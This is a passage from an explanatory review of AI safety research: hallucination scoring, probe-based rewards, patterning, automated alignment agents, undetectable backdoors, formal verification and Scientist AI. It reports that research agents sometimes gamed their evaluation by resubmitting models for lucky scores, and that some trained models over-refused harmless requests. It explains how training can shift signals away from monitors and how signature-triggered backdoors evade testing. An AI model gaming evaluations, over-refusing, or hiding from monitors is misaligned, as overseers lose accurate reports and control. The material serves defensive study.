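The proof covers the two ways the rule can fail. If the rule accepts a wrong answer, the model must write that answer fairly often, which adds to its false answers. If the rule rejects a valid answer, the model has given that answer too little probability, and most of the missing probability must have gone to wrong answers unless the model is badly calibrated.

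For example, suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date and misclassifies the valid half of the mixture. The formula then gives a false-answer rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, almost exactly the error rate of random guessing.

The theorem doesn't make invented facts inevitable. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would have a large calibration gap because its training data rarely contain that answer. Kalai and colleagues also point out that the proof requires no assumptions about neural networks. It is therefore a result about statistical learning in general and doesn't provide the missing theory of deep learning.

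Their practical advice concerns tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that admits ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting points for errors:

penalty for a wrong answer = t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 75%, a correct answer adds 1 point, a wrong answer subtracts 3, and declining to answer scores 0. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering loses 0.6 points on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6), so declining is better. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

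Some evaluators have started to penalize wrong answers. In November 2025 the company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. But Kalai and colleagues wanted the established benchmarks to change, because developers compete on those, and a separate test for invented facts leaves the reward for guessing in place on the others. They didn't test how much changing the scoring would reduce false answers, so the remedy is plausible but its effect is unknown.

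### Using internal features as rewards

Checking every claim in a long answer takes a lot of work, but a model's internal activity often contains information about whether a claim is likely to be true. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used that information to train Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to invent fewer facts.

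Researchers first used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than Gemma, to check claims with web searches. They then trained probes on Gemma's internal activity to predict Gemini's verdicts. When the probes flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored the result, and these scores were the rewards for reinforcement learning. Running the probes over 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini for the same job would have cost an estimated $344,000.

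The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, training by itself prevented only about 10, and corrections resolved another 13. Inserting those corrections into the answer as the model wrote it prevented the other 35, apparently by making the model more careful in what followed. Without the new training, the same monitoring and inserted corrections still reduced the original model's false claims by roughly 31%.

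The model lost little ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and nine other benchmarks changed by no more than about a point. The trained model also made as many claims per answer as before when nobody inserted corrections, so it hadn't just become vaguer. But the full system needs extra computation whenever it runs, because it drafts 32 responses to each flagged claim and picks the best. It also missed 44% of the false claims and mishandled 42% of those it caught.

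Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results. If Gemini makes systematic errors, the probes could have learned them, and the evaluation would not have revealed them. Prasad and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

### How training can spoil a signal

Feature-based rewards carry a hazard that ordinary monitoring doesn't. Suppose a model's activity has two numbers, and the first is high whenever the model makes a false claim. A probe that reads this number is a good lie detector, in a loose sense, as long as nobody trains on it. Once training rewards a low reading, the model can earn the reward by making fewer false claims, or by moving the information from the first number to the second:

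before training: (3, 0), which the probe flags

after training: (0, 3), which the probe misses

Gradient descent makes whichever changes raise the reward most easily. If those changes move the information a monitor relies on to another part of the model's internal activity, the model is no more honest than before, and its developers have lost a way to detect dishonesty. A real model's internal activity consists of thousands of numbers, so the information could move to many places. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues showed that such changes can defeat monitors of internal activity while the model still behaves badly.

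Prasad and colleagues reduced the danger by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the text that the trained model produces. The trained model can then affect its reward only through the text it writes. It could still learn to write false statements that the probes would reward, so they also required the text to be clear and on topic. After training, the probes selected good corrections about equally well from either model's activity, which suggests that the trained model's activity still contained the signal. But training lasted only 360 steps, and they acknowledge that longer training might change this result.

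Even with a frozen copy, training can lower a probe's detection rate by removing the errors that the probe was good at finding. Suppose a probe detects 60 of a model's 100 false claims, and training actually eliminates 50 of those 60. The model now makes half as many false claims, but the probe detects only 10 of the 50 that remain, so its detection rate has dropped from 60% to 20%. This happens even though the remaining false claims are no harder to detect than before.

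Persona vectors and concept ablation may have a similar weakness. If a model can't use one direction during fine-tuning, it might learn the unwanted behavior through another, and a monitor on the original direction would then miss it. Developers can keep some probes out of training and use them only to check for the behavior. This helps most when those probes rely on different information from the ones used in training, which is hard to establish without knowing how the model represents the behavior.

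### Choosing data with singular learning theory

A method called patterning depends much more on a theory of learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argued that developers need to understand how training data determine which algorithm a network learns. In *Patterning* (2026), George Wang and Daniel Murfet, a coauthor of that paper, then tried to do the reverse, starting with the internal structure they wanted and calculating which data should produce it.

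They first measure susceptibilities. A susceptibility is the amount by which some internal quantity would change if a particular kind of example became slightly more common in the training data. For small changes, the effects add up:

change in structure = χ × change in data

where χ is a table with a row for each internal quantity and a column for each kind of example. To find the right data, one solves this equation in reverse. Suppose that adding a unit of text A strengthens one circuit by 2 and another by 1, while adding a unit of text B strengthens both by 1. To strengthen only the first circuit by 1, one would add a unit of A and remove a unit of B.

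In one experiment, researchers tried to control the formation of the induction circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters. This circuit helps a model continue a repeated phrase by copying what came next the last time. The researchers used a calculation to identify training tokens linked to the circuit. When training ignored those tokens, the circuit hardly formed. When they counted four times as much as usual, it formed earlier and was stronger.

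Their other experiment is closer to a safety problem because two different algorithms fit the training data equally well. Small transformers learned to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((", so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets.

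In singular learning theory, when two solutions fit the data equally well, the simpler one should be favored, meaning the one with the lower local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise the coefficient of one solution but not the other. Both solutions classified these examples the same way, so adding them didn't directly show which solution was right. The researchers then trained 100 networks on each version of the data and tested them on the strings they had left out, where only networks that checked the nesting would do well.

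With the original data, average accuracy on those strings was 31%. Data designed to favor counting lowered it to 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned to count. Data designed to favor nesting raised it to only 50%. Wang and Murfet had meant to favor nesting by making counting more complex, but their measurements showed that the new examples made nesting simpler instead. They suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for an equation that holds only for small changes.

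The theory therefore predicted the direction of both effects but correctly explained only one, and it worked better for producing the wrong algorithm than the right one. This is still impressive control, because the networks were never trained on an example where the two algorithms give different answers. The result also gives some support to using Bayesian calculations as a guide to gradient descent, although nobody has proved that the two are linked for networks like these.

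Patterning is a long way from practical use in safety training. To find the useful examples, Wang and Murfet needed a collection of trained networks that included both algorithms. Developers who worry that a model has a hidden objective usually don't have a second model known to lack it. And when developers know how two algorithms differ, they can often add examples that distinguish them. Here, that would have meant including the missing strings.

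*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) is part of an effort to apply singular learning theory to much larger models. It cites a follow-up that uses susceptibilities to remove biases from reward models. That would be a more useful test than brackets, because biased scores contributed to OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o.

### Automated search as a comparison

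If developers can repair models by trying many changes and keeping the ones that work, they may not need to understand the models first. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how far this can go. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and compliance with jailbreaks. (Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude.)

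For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. They could also build on one another's results. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

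A model that rose from 60% to 70% on a benchmark would have closed 25% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They rejected methods that significantly reduced mathematical ability, general knowledge or instruction following.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, and the leading methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. In the seven areas where experienced safety researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favors the agents, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't test it, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. Chen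 and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest.

Search had a problem similar to the one with internal signals. When agents optimized a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material that a model reads), they achieved 71% of the possible improvement on it, but 2% and −12% on two other benchmarks for the same fault. The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly for resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

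In a test of ten faults at once on a 32-billion-parameter model, the main drawback was excessive refusal of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues rejected the highest-scoring version for this reason, even though it scored more than twice as high as the best acceptable one.

The experiment closest to a commercial product used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't received most of its safety training. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Its best version of the model, trained on about 2,400 examples, scored 65% in an automated audit of behavior, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. The comparison somewhat favors the agent, because it was optimizing for that audit. But the agent could change only the training data, so it came within 7 percentage points of Anthropic's result without steering the model's internal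 activity or using any theory of how data shape a network.

### Did theory add anything that search did not?

The agents used what interpretability researchers had already learned, so the search doesn't provide a clean comparison. Many of their methods against jailbreaks edited a direction in the model's activity that controls refusals. Researchers had identified this direction in 2024. About a quarter of the methods across all ten faults used steering.

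For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search several times with some techniques forbidden, which gives a rough idea of how much the internal methods contributed:

| What the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any data they could construct | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
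| Any technique, including steering | 26.4% |

The winning method steered a copy of the model away from a sycophantic direction and trained the original to imitate that copy. Steering seems to have helped, but the agents achieved about 70% of the best score without it. The remaining 30% or so may not all come from steering, because the last row also allowed other techniques, such as training on preferences between answers. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, on one small model, and compared the results only on the benchmarks that the agents were optimizing.

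This suggests that when people can already measure a fault, knowledge of a model's internals helps, but search can produce most of the improvement. Theory of deep learning in the narrower sense contributed even less. The agents didn't need singular learning theory to reduce sycophancy, and patterning has not yet repaired a comparable fault in a model that people use.

A stronger argument for understanding models is that it helps researchers diagnose problems. Qi and colleagues' original chat model gave harmful answers to very few plain requests, so a search that optimized only its score on those requests would have had almost nothing to improve. By comparing the model before and after safety training, they found that its refusals were shallow and learned which further tests to run. Agents could probably have discovered the repair once those tests existed, but someone first had to recognize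 that the tests were needed.

Chen and colleagues note the same limitation for unknown and rare faults, because the agents would have no benchmark to optimize. A hidden objective that affects one conversation in a million is such a fault. Interpretability could reveal that something is wrong, provided the method can detect rare features, which current sparse autoencoders often miss. Patterning is meant to prevent such an objective from forming, but researchers can currently use it to choose between two algorithms only when they already have examples of both.

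## Can a useful theory arrive in time, and would it favor safety?

A theory of deep learning would help most with faults that nobody has thought to measure, but only if theorists develop it before those faults do serious harm. Skeptics doubt that theorists can do so in time, and some also question whether they should try, since the same theory would help companies build more capable systems sooner.

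### Is any theory as complicated as the network?

In *AI and World Models*, Robert Worden of the Active Inference Institute argues that nobody will ever have a manageable theory of a large network. He imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, we learn that 120 entries are right, but we have no reason to trust the next one, because the only theory of the program is the table itself. Worden thinks a theory of a large network would likewise be a catalogue of billions of weights, and the only way to get a prediction from it would be to run the network.

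He supports this with a rule from Bayesian philosophy of science, that we should believe a theory only if it accounts for more information than it takes to state. A catalogue of 10 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes 160 billion bits to state. No realistic set of test results contains that much information.

The comparison with the table is partly unfair because trained networks usually do well on new inputs that resemble their training data, while a table of unknown origin gives no reason to expect correct answers to new questions. The networks' weights must therefore contain regularities that a shorter description could capture. Researchers have found such a description for some small networks. Levine cites a transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It turns each number into rotations and combines them, so a person can explain what it does without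 listing its weights.

Simon and colleagues concede that explaining language models in this way will be "a heavy lift" and take a long time. In the near term they hope for theories of separate parts of deep learning, such as choosing optimizers or tracing a model's output to particular training examples. They compare this to the discovery that matter consists of atoms, which didn't explain every material but let scientists ask better questions. They answer the objection that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that the networks worth explaining are recent, many more people now study them, and major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. They still expect a theory to settle ten large open questions within the next decade, including why test loss falls at the rate it does as models grow.

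These partial theories are a good answer to the claim that no theory is possible, but they don't provide the general statement about untested inputs that Worden wants for safety. His example is that steam locomotives run on rails. Locomotives are complicated, but a safety case for them doesn't need to cover fields and beaches. Nobody has found a comparable property of large language models, and the success of partial theories elsewhere doesn't show that one exists.

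### Assurances that mathematics rules out

Mathematicians have proved that some assurances about networks are impossible. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest company could train a classifier for a client and hide a flaw in it that no efficient test would find.

Their method uses digital signatures, which are strings of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If the least noticeable digits of an input form a valid signature of the rest, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it works normally. The company can use its key to control the result for any input by changing the input slightly. To trigger this behavior, testers without the key would have to forge a signature. A signature of 128 binary digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values,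 so a classifier could pass millions of tests and still contain the hidden check.

The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently, as much of internet security does. It also assumes that testers can only send inputs and read outputs, since someone who examined the network might notice what was added. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved, under further assumptions, that in certain simple kinds of network the flaw stays hidden even from people who can see every weight.

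The result concerns deliberate sabotage, so it doesn't show that ordinary training creates such flaws, and it doesn't prevent honest developers from building networks that are easy to verify. It is also consistent with the guarantees from randomized smoothing, which cover only the smoothed classifier, not the original. But it means that inspecting a finished network can't fully replace knowing who trained it and how.

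In the same year, Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved a different kind of limit that doesn't involve an attacker. They studied problems such as reconstructing a medical image from incomplete measurements. For some of these problems, there is a network that is accurate and also stable, meaning that small measurement errors cause only small errors in the image. But no algorithm can reliably find that network, however much data and time it has.

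This is possible because computers read only a limited number of digits of any number. Suppose a program must output 1 if a quantity is negative and 0 otherwise. If the first million digits after the decimal point are all zero, the next could still reveal a tiny negative number, so the program can never safely stop. Training can involve equally delicate decisions. Colbrook and colleagues found that an algorithm may be able to find a network that is correct to two digits even when no algorithm can reliably find one that is correct to three.

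Their theorem covers the hardest cases in a class of problems, and practical problems may be easier. They also identified conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable networks, and constructed some of these networks. Both results therefore rule out a theory that could certify any network for any task, but not guarantees about networks designed to be verified.

### Should safety rely on engineering?

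Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued in 2022 that safety researchers should learn from how deep learning advanced. Most progress came from experiments, benchmarks and larger models, while theorists tended to explain methods that already worked. On this view, researchers who wait for a theory will probably have little influence on the systems companies build, and would do better to work on problems they can measure now. Interpretability researchers who have turned to practical tasks reason similarly.

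The history of training methods strongly supports this argument. Batch normalization, for example, spread through the field even though its original explanation was probably wrong. But people who improve capabilities can tolerate more mistakes than people who are responsible for safety. A team that wants a faster optimizer can try 100 ideas and keep the three that work, losing only time and money on the rest. But a team deciding whether to release a powerful agent needs to know about failures that haven't happened yet, and it may not be able to undo the first one.

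This is a good reason to want assurances, but a theory of deep learning may not be the best way to get them. Boiler inspectors got assurances from a water test and a simple formula. Safety researchers could likewise make progress with a narrow theory of one failure, if they can use it to decide which test to run.

### Does theory help capabilities more than safety?

Hendrycks and Woodside also warned that safety research can speed up progress in capabilities. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate areas of safety research, and one respondent had the same worry about predicting the capabilities of larger models. Such predictions would let people prepare for dangerous capabilities but also show companies which capabilities they could reach by spending more.

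So far, theory has mostly helped developers build better models. They use scaling laws to divide their computing budgets and theories of network width to copy settings from small models to large ones.

Some results, however, mainly benefit safety. The precaution that follows from the theorem about subliminal learning is to pair models with different starting weights, which doesn't make either model more capable. Certified robustness usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a company that only wanted a higher test score would have no reason to use it.

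Theory that speeds up both safety and capability work could still reduce the danger if it saves more years of safety work than of capability work. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose dangerous systems are 10 years away and adequate safety methods are 12 years away, a gap of two years. If theory makes both kinds of work 25% faster, they take 8 and 9.6 years, and the gap shrinks to 1.6 years. If capability work gets 25% faster but safety work only 10%, safety takes 10.9 years and the gap grows to 2.9.

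Theorists can influence whether their work favors safety by choosing which questions to study. A method for predicting the average loss of a larger model is immediately useful to anyone who wants to build one. It would be more useful for safety to predict which of two behaviors a network will learn from ambiguous data, although companies would also want to do this to make their products reliable.

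### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers would rather change how people build AI than explain existing networks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes the AI system's environment, and a safety specification defines, in the world model's terms, what the system must do or avoid. A verifier then determines how far the system satisfies the specification. The verifier can use a formal proof, or it can calculate the probability of failure if the calculation's error shrinks at a known rate.

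Dalrymple and colleagues think this is necessary because they consider evaluations, which developers now mainly rely on, insufficient for safety-critical uses. Worden reaches a similar conclusion from his argument about weights. If a provably safe guardrail can veto whatever a network proposes, people can argue that the whole system is safe without knowing how the network works.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Levine imagines a pizza drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address. A verifier that used the same map could prove that the drone always lands where it should, and the drone would still land in traffic. In terms of probabilities,

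chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the world model is right + chance that the world model is wrong

If the verifier proves that the first term is below one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong in some important way, the limit on the total is still about one in 1,000. More work on the proof wouldn't lower that limit.

In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that advocates of formal verification haven't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because they now have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson writes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal verification for decades. He is extremely skeptical that it will provide strong guarantees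 against major AI threats in the near term.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts most of Dickson's specific points and grants that few people use formal methods today. But the commenter argues that past experience may be a poor guide, because AI systems will soon be much better at mathematics and people will face much more powerful adversaries. Better mathematical ability could make proofs easier to produce, but it wouldn't by itself make a world model accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a model's assumptions may hold only some of the time, and that a more abstract model may be easier to verify but predict less accurately.

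A learned world model would bring back the original problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews research on such models and concludes that accurate predictions aren't enough to establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions. Worden wants engineers to build the world model with conventional software instead. He also thinks it must cover people's social and mental lives, where much of the harm from AI would occur, but nobody has a verified model of those. The framework therefore looks most promising for narrow physical tasks, such as advising aircraft how to avoid collisions, and least promising for chatbots.

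### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has proposed a different design called Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a system that explains the world but doesn't act in it. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. As a guardrail for an AI agent, the system would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance were too high:

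allow the action only if P(harm | action) < limit

Bengio and colleagues take several steps to keep the system from developing goals. For example, the system can make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, which removes any incentive for self-fulfilling predictions. According to *AI Safety* (2026), training also distinguishes what people say from what is true. If a company says its product is safe, the system records that the company said so and separately estimates whether it is true.

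Bengio and colleagues also claim that the system would become safer with more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. But they expect to use neural networks to approximate this solution, and nobody can prove how close training will get. The errors that matter most may barely affect the loss. Suppose a rare kind of action has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, but the network estimates one in 10 million. With the usual logarithmic loss, this mistake adds only about 0.008 to the average loss on such actions. If they make up one in 10,000 training examples, it adds less than a millionth to the overall loss. But a guardrail that blocks actions only when the estimated chance of disaster exceeds one in a million would let all of these through.

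*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the Scientist AI design as a bet on architecture, in which growing capabilities go into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended action. Some critics doubt that prediction and action can stay separate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a sufficiently powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something like persistent goals could arise wherever its model of the world was wrong. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI can't reliably filter out every harmful prompt to a more powerful, untrusted system, and that if the two were equally capable, there would be little reason to use the untrusted one.

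Another obstacle is that companies want agents that get things done. In an interview with Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged this and said he could have explained better how a predictor without goals would help in a world where people are building agents. The guardrail is part of his answer, but it would have to be good enough and cheap enough for companies to let it block their agents' actions.

### Time, money and open problems

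Experts have given theory a low priority. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical safety research, and 53 responded. Respondents rated an area's importance by whether solving its problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated its tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Each area's score is its average importance times its average tractability. The table shows five of the 76 areas that received enough ratings to rank.

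| Research area | Rank | Importance (1–5) | Tractability (1–5) | Score | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new capabilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| How language models reason, and their limits | 12 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 3–4 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 68 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 8.89 | 3 |
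| Optimization and the shape of the loss | 76 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Only three people rated the foundations of deep learning. If one of them had given it one more point for importance, the area would have risen from 68th to 64th. The two-year horizon also counts against any research that needs a decade. But the low importance ratings are harder to dismiss, because respondents were supposed to assume that the area's main problems had been solved, and these three still weren't convinced that the results would prevent severe harm.

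The top-ranked area could also count as theory, since prediction is one purpose of a theory. The respondents seem to have valued predictions about dangerous behavior much more than explanations of how training works.

Levine, a mathematician, is trying to recruit colleagues to work on questions more directly related to safety. His September 2026 invitation presents eight open problems for people with no experience in the field. One comes from an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so "move right" and "go to the coin" worked equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent kept going right.

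Levine reduces the game to one dimension and uses a two-layer network. During training, the coin appears in a random place in a small fraction ε of the games. The problem is to calculate the probability that the trained network moves right when the coin is elsewhere, given ε, the network's width and the form of its input. For a linear policy, mathematicians can already prove that the form of the input determines the outcome. For ordinary networks, the problem is unsolved for every value of ε, even at width two.

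Safety researchers most want to know what a network will do where its training data don't settle the matter, and the coin problem is a simple case of this. It also shows how far theorists are from answering that question for a language model. Meanwhile, the length of software task that AI systems can complete about half the time has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently, according to Levine. Even at the slower rate, that would be about 17 doublings in the decade that Simon and colleagues allow for their open questions. The trend may not last that long, but theorists who study today's systems could easily finish long after developers have replaced those systems.

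Rapid progress in AI has already changed how one government agency spends its money. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a program called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led before Nora Ammann took over. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the program originally planned to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business and in safety-critical fields. The program stopped one funding phase shortly before applications closed. That phase would have paid a special team to develop the AI capabilities the program needed, but the program's leaders said in an interview published by ARIA (2025) that they expected many of those capabilities to arrive soon without the program's help.

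The program has since put more effort into mathematical tools for assurance and into cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. A funding call opened on September 4, 2026, with a first deadline of October 31, but ARIA expects to support only a few projects and may choose none in a given round. Levine also lists the UK AI Security Institute as a funder of AI safety work. ARIA's program is mainly about verifying what systems do, so it doesn't replace support for research on how networks learn.

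### Could AI systems write the theory?

If AI systems can do mathematics, a useful theory may not take decades. Levine describes an early example from July 2026, when he had Anthropic's Claude Fable write about 200 pages of open problems in one night and then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether they were well posed, unsolved and relevant to safety. While checking one of them, Sol found a gap in Andrew Critch's proof, published in a logic journal in 2019, about when programs that can read each other's code will cooperate. Sol proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions. Other researchers have proved a version of the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

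In this case an AI system caught a mistake that had been in print for seven years, and Lean let people check the mathematics without trusting the system. Proof checking could make theoretical work much faster. It is also a good defense against a system that makes errors or tries to mislead its users, because a false proof won't pass, however persuasive it sounds.

But a computer can't check in this way whether a theorem describes real networks. It took experiments to show that the theory behind copying learning rates rests on an assumption that fails for most of a long training run. Levine gives the example of a tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. If an AI system wrote thousands of theorems about the safety of its successor, people would still have to read the definitions and decide whether "safe" meant what they needed.

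Simon and colleagues doubt that AI systems working alone will suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and expect breakthroughs to come from experts working with AI. They think people will need a theory they can read, unless they are willing to let AI systems police themselves. This seems right for safety, but it limits how much time AI can save, because machines may soon write proofs faster than people can judge whether the theorems are worth proving.

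People could also gain time by slowing AI development. Levine suggests that the safest course may be not to build superhuman systems until there is a sound science of AI. When he finished his paper, a bill to ban superintelligence was before the House of Commons, and a member of the US Congress had announced another.
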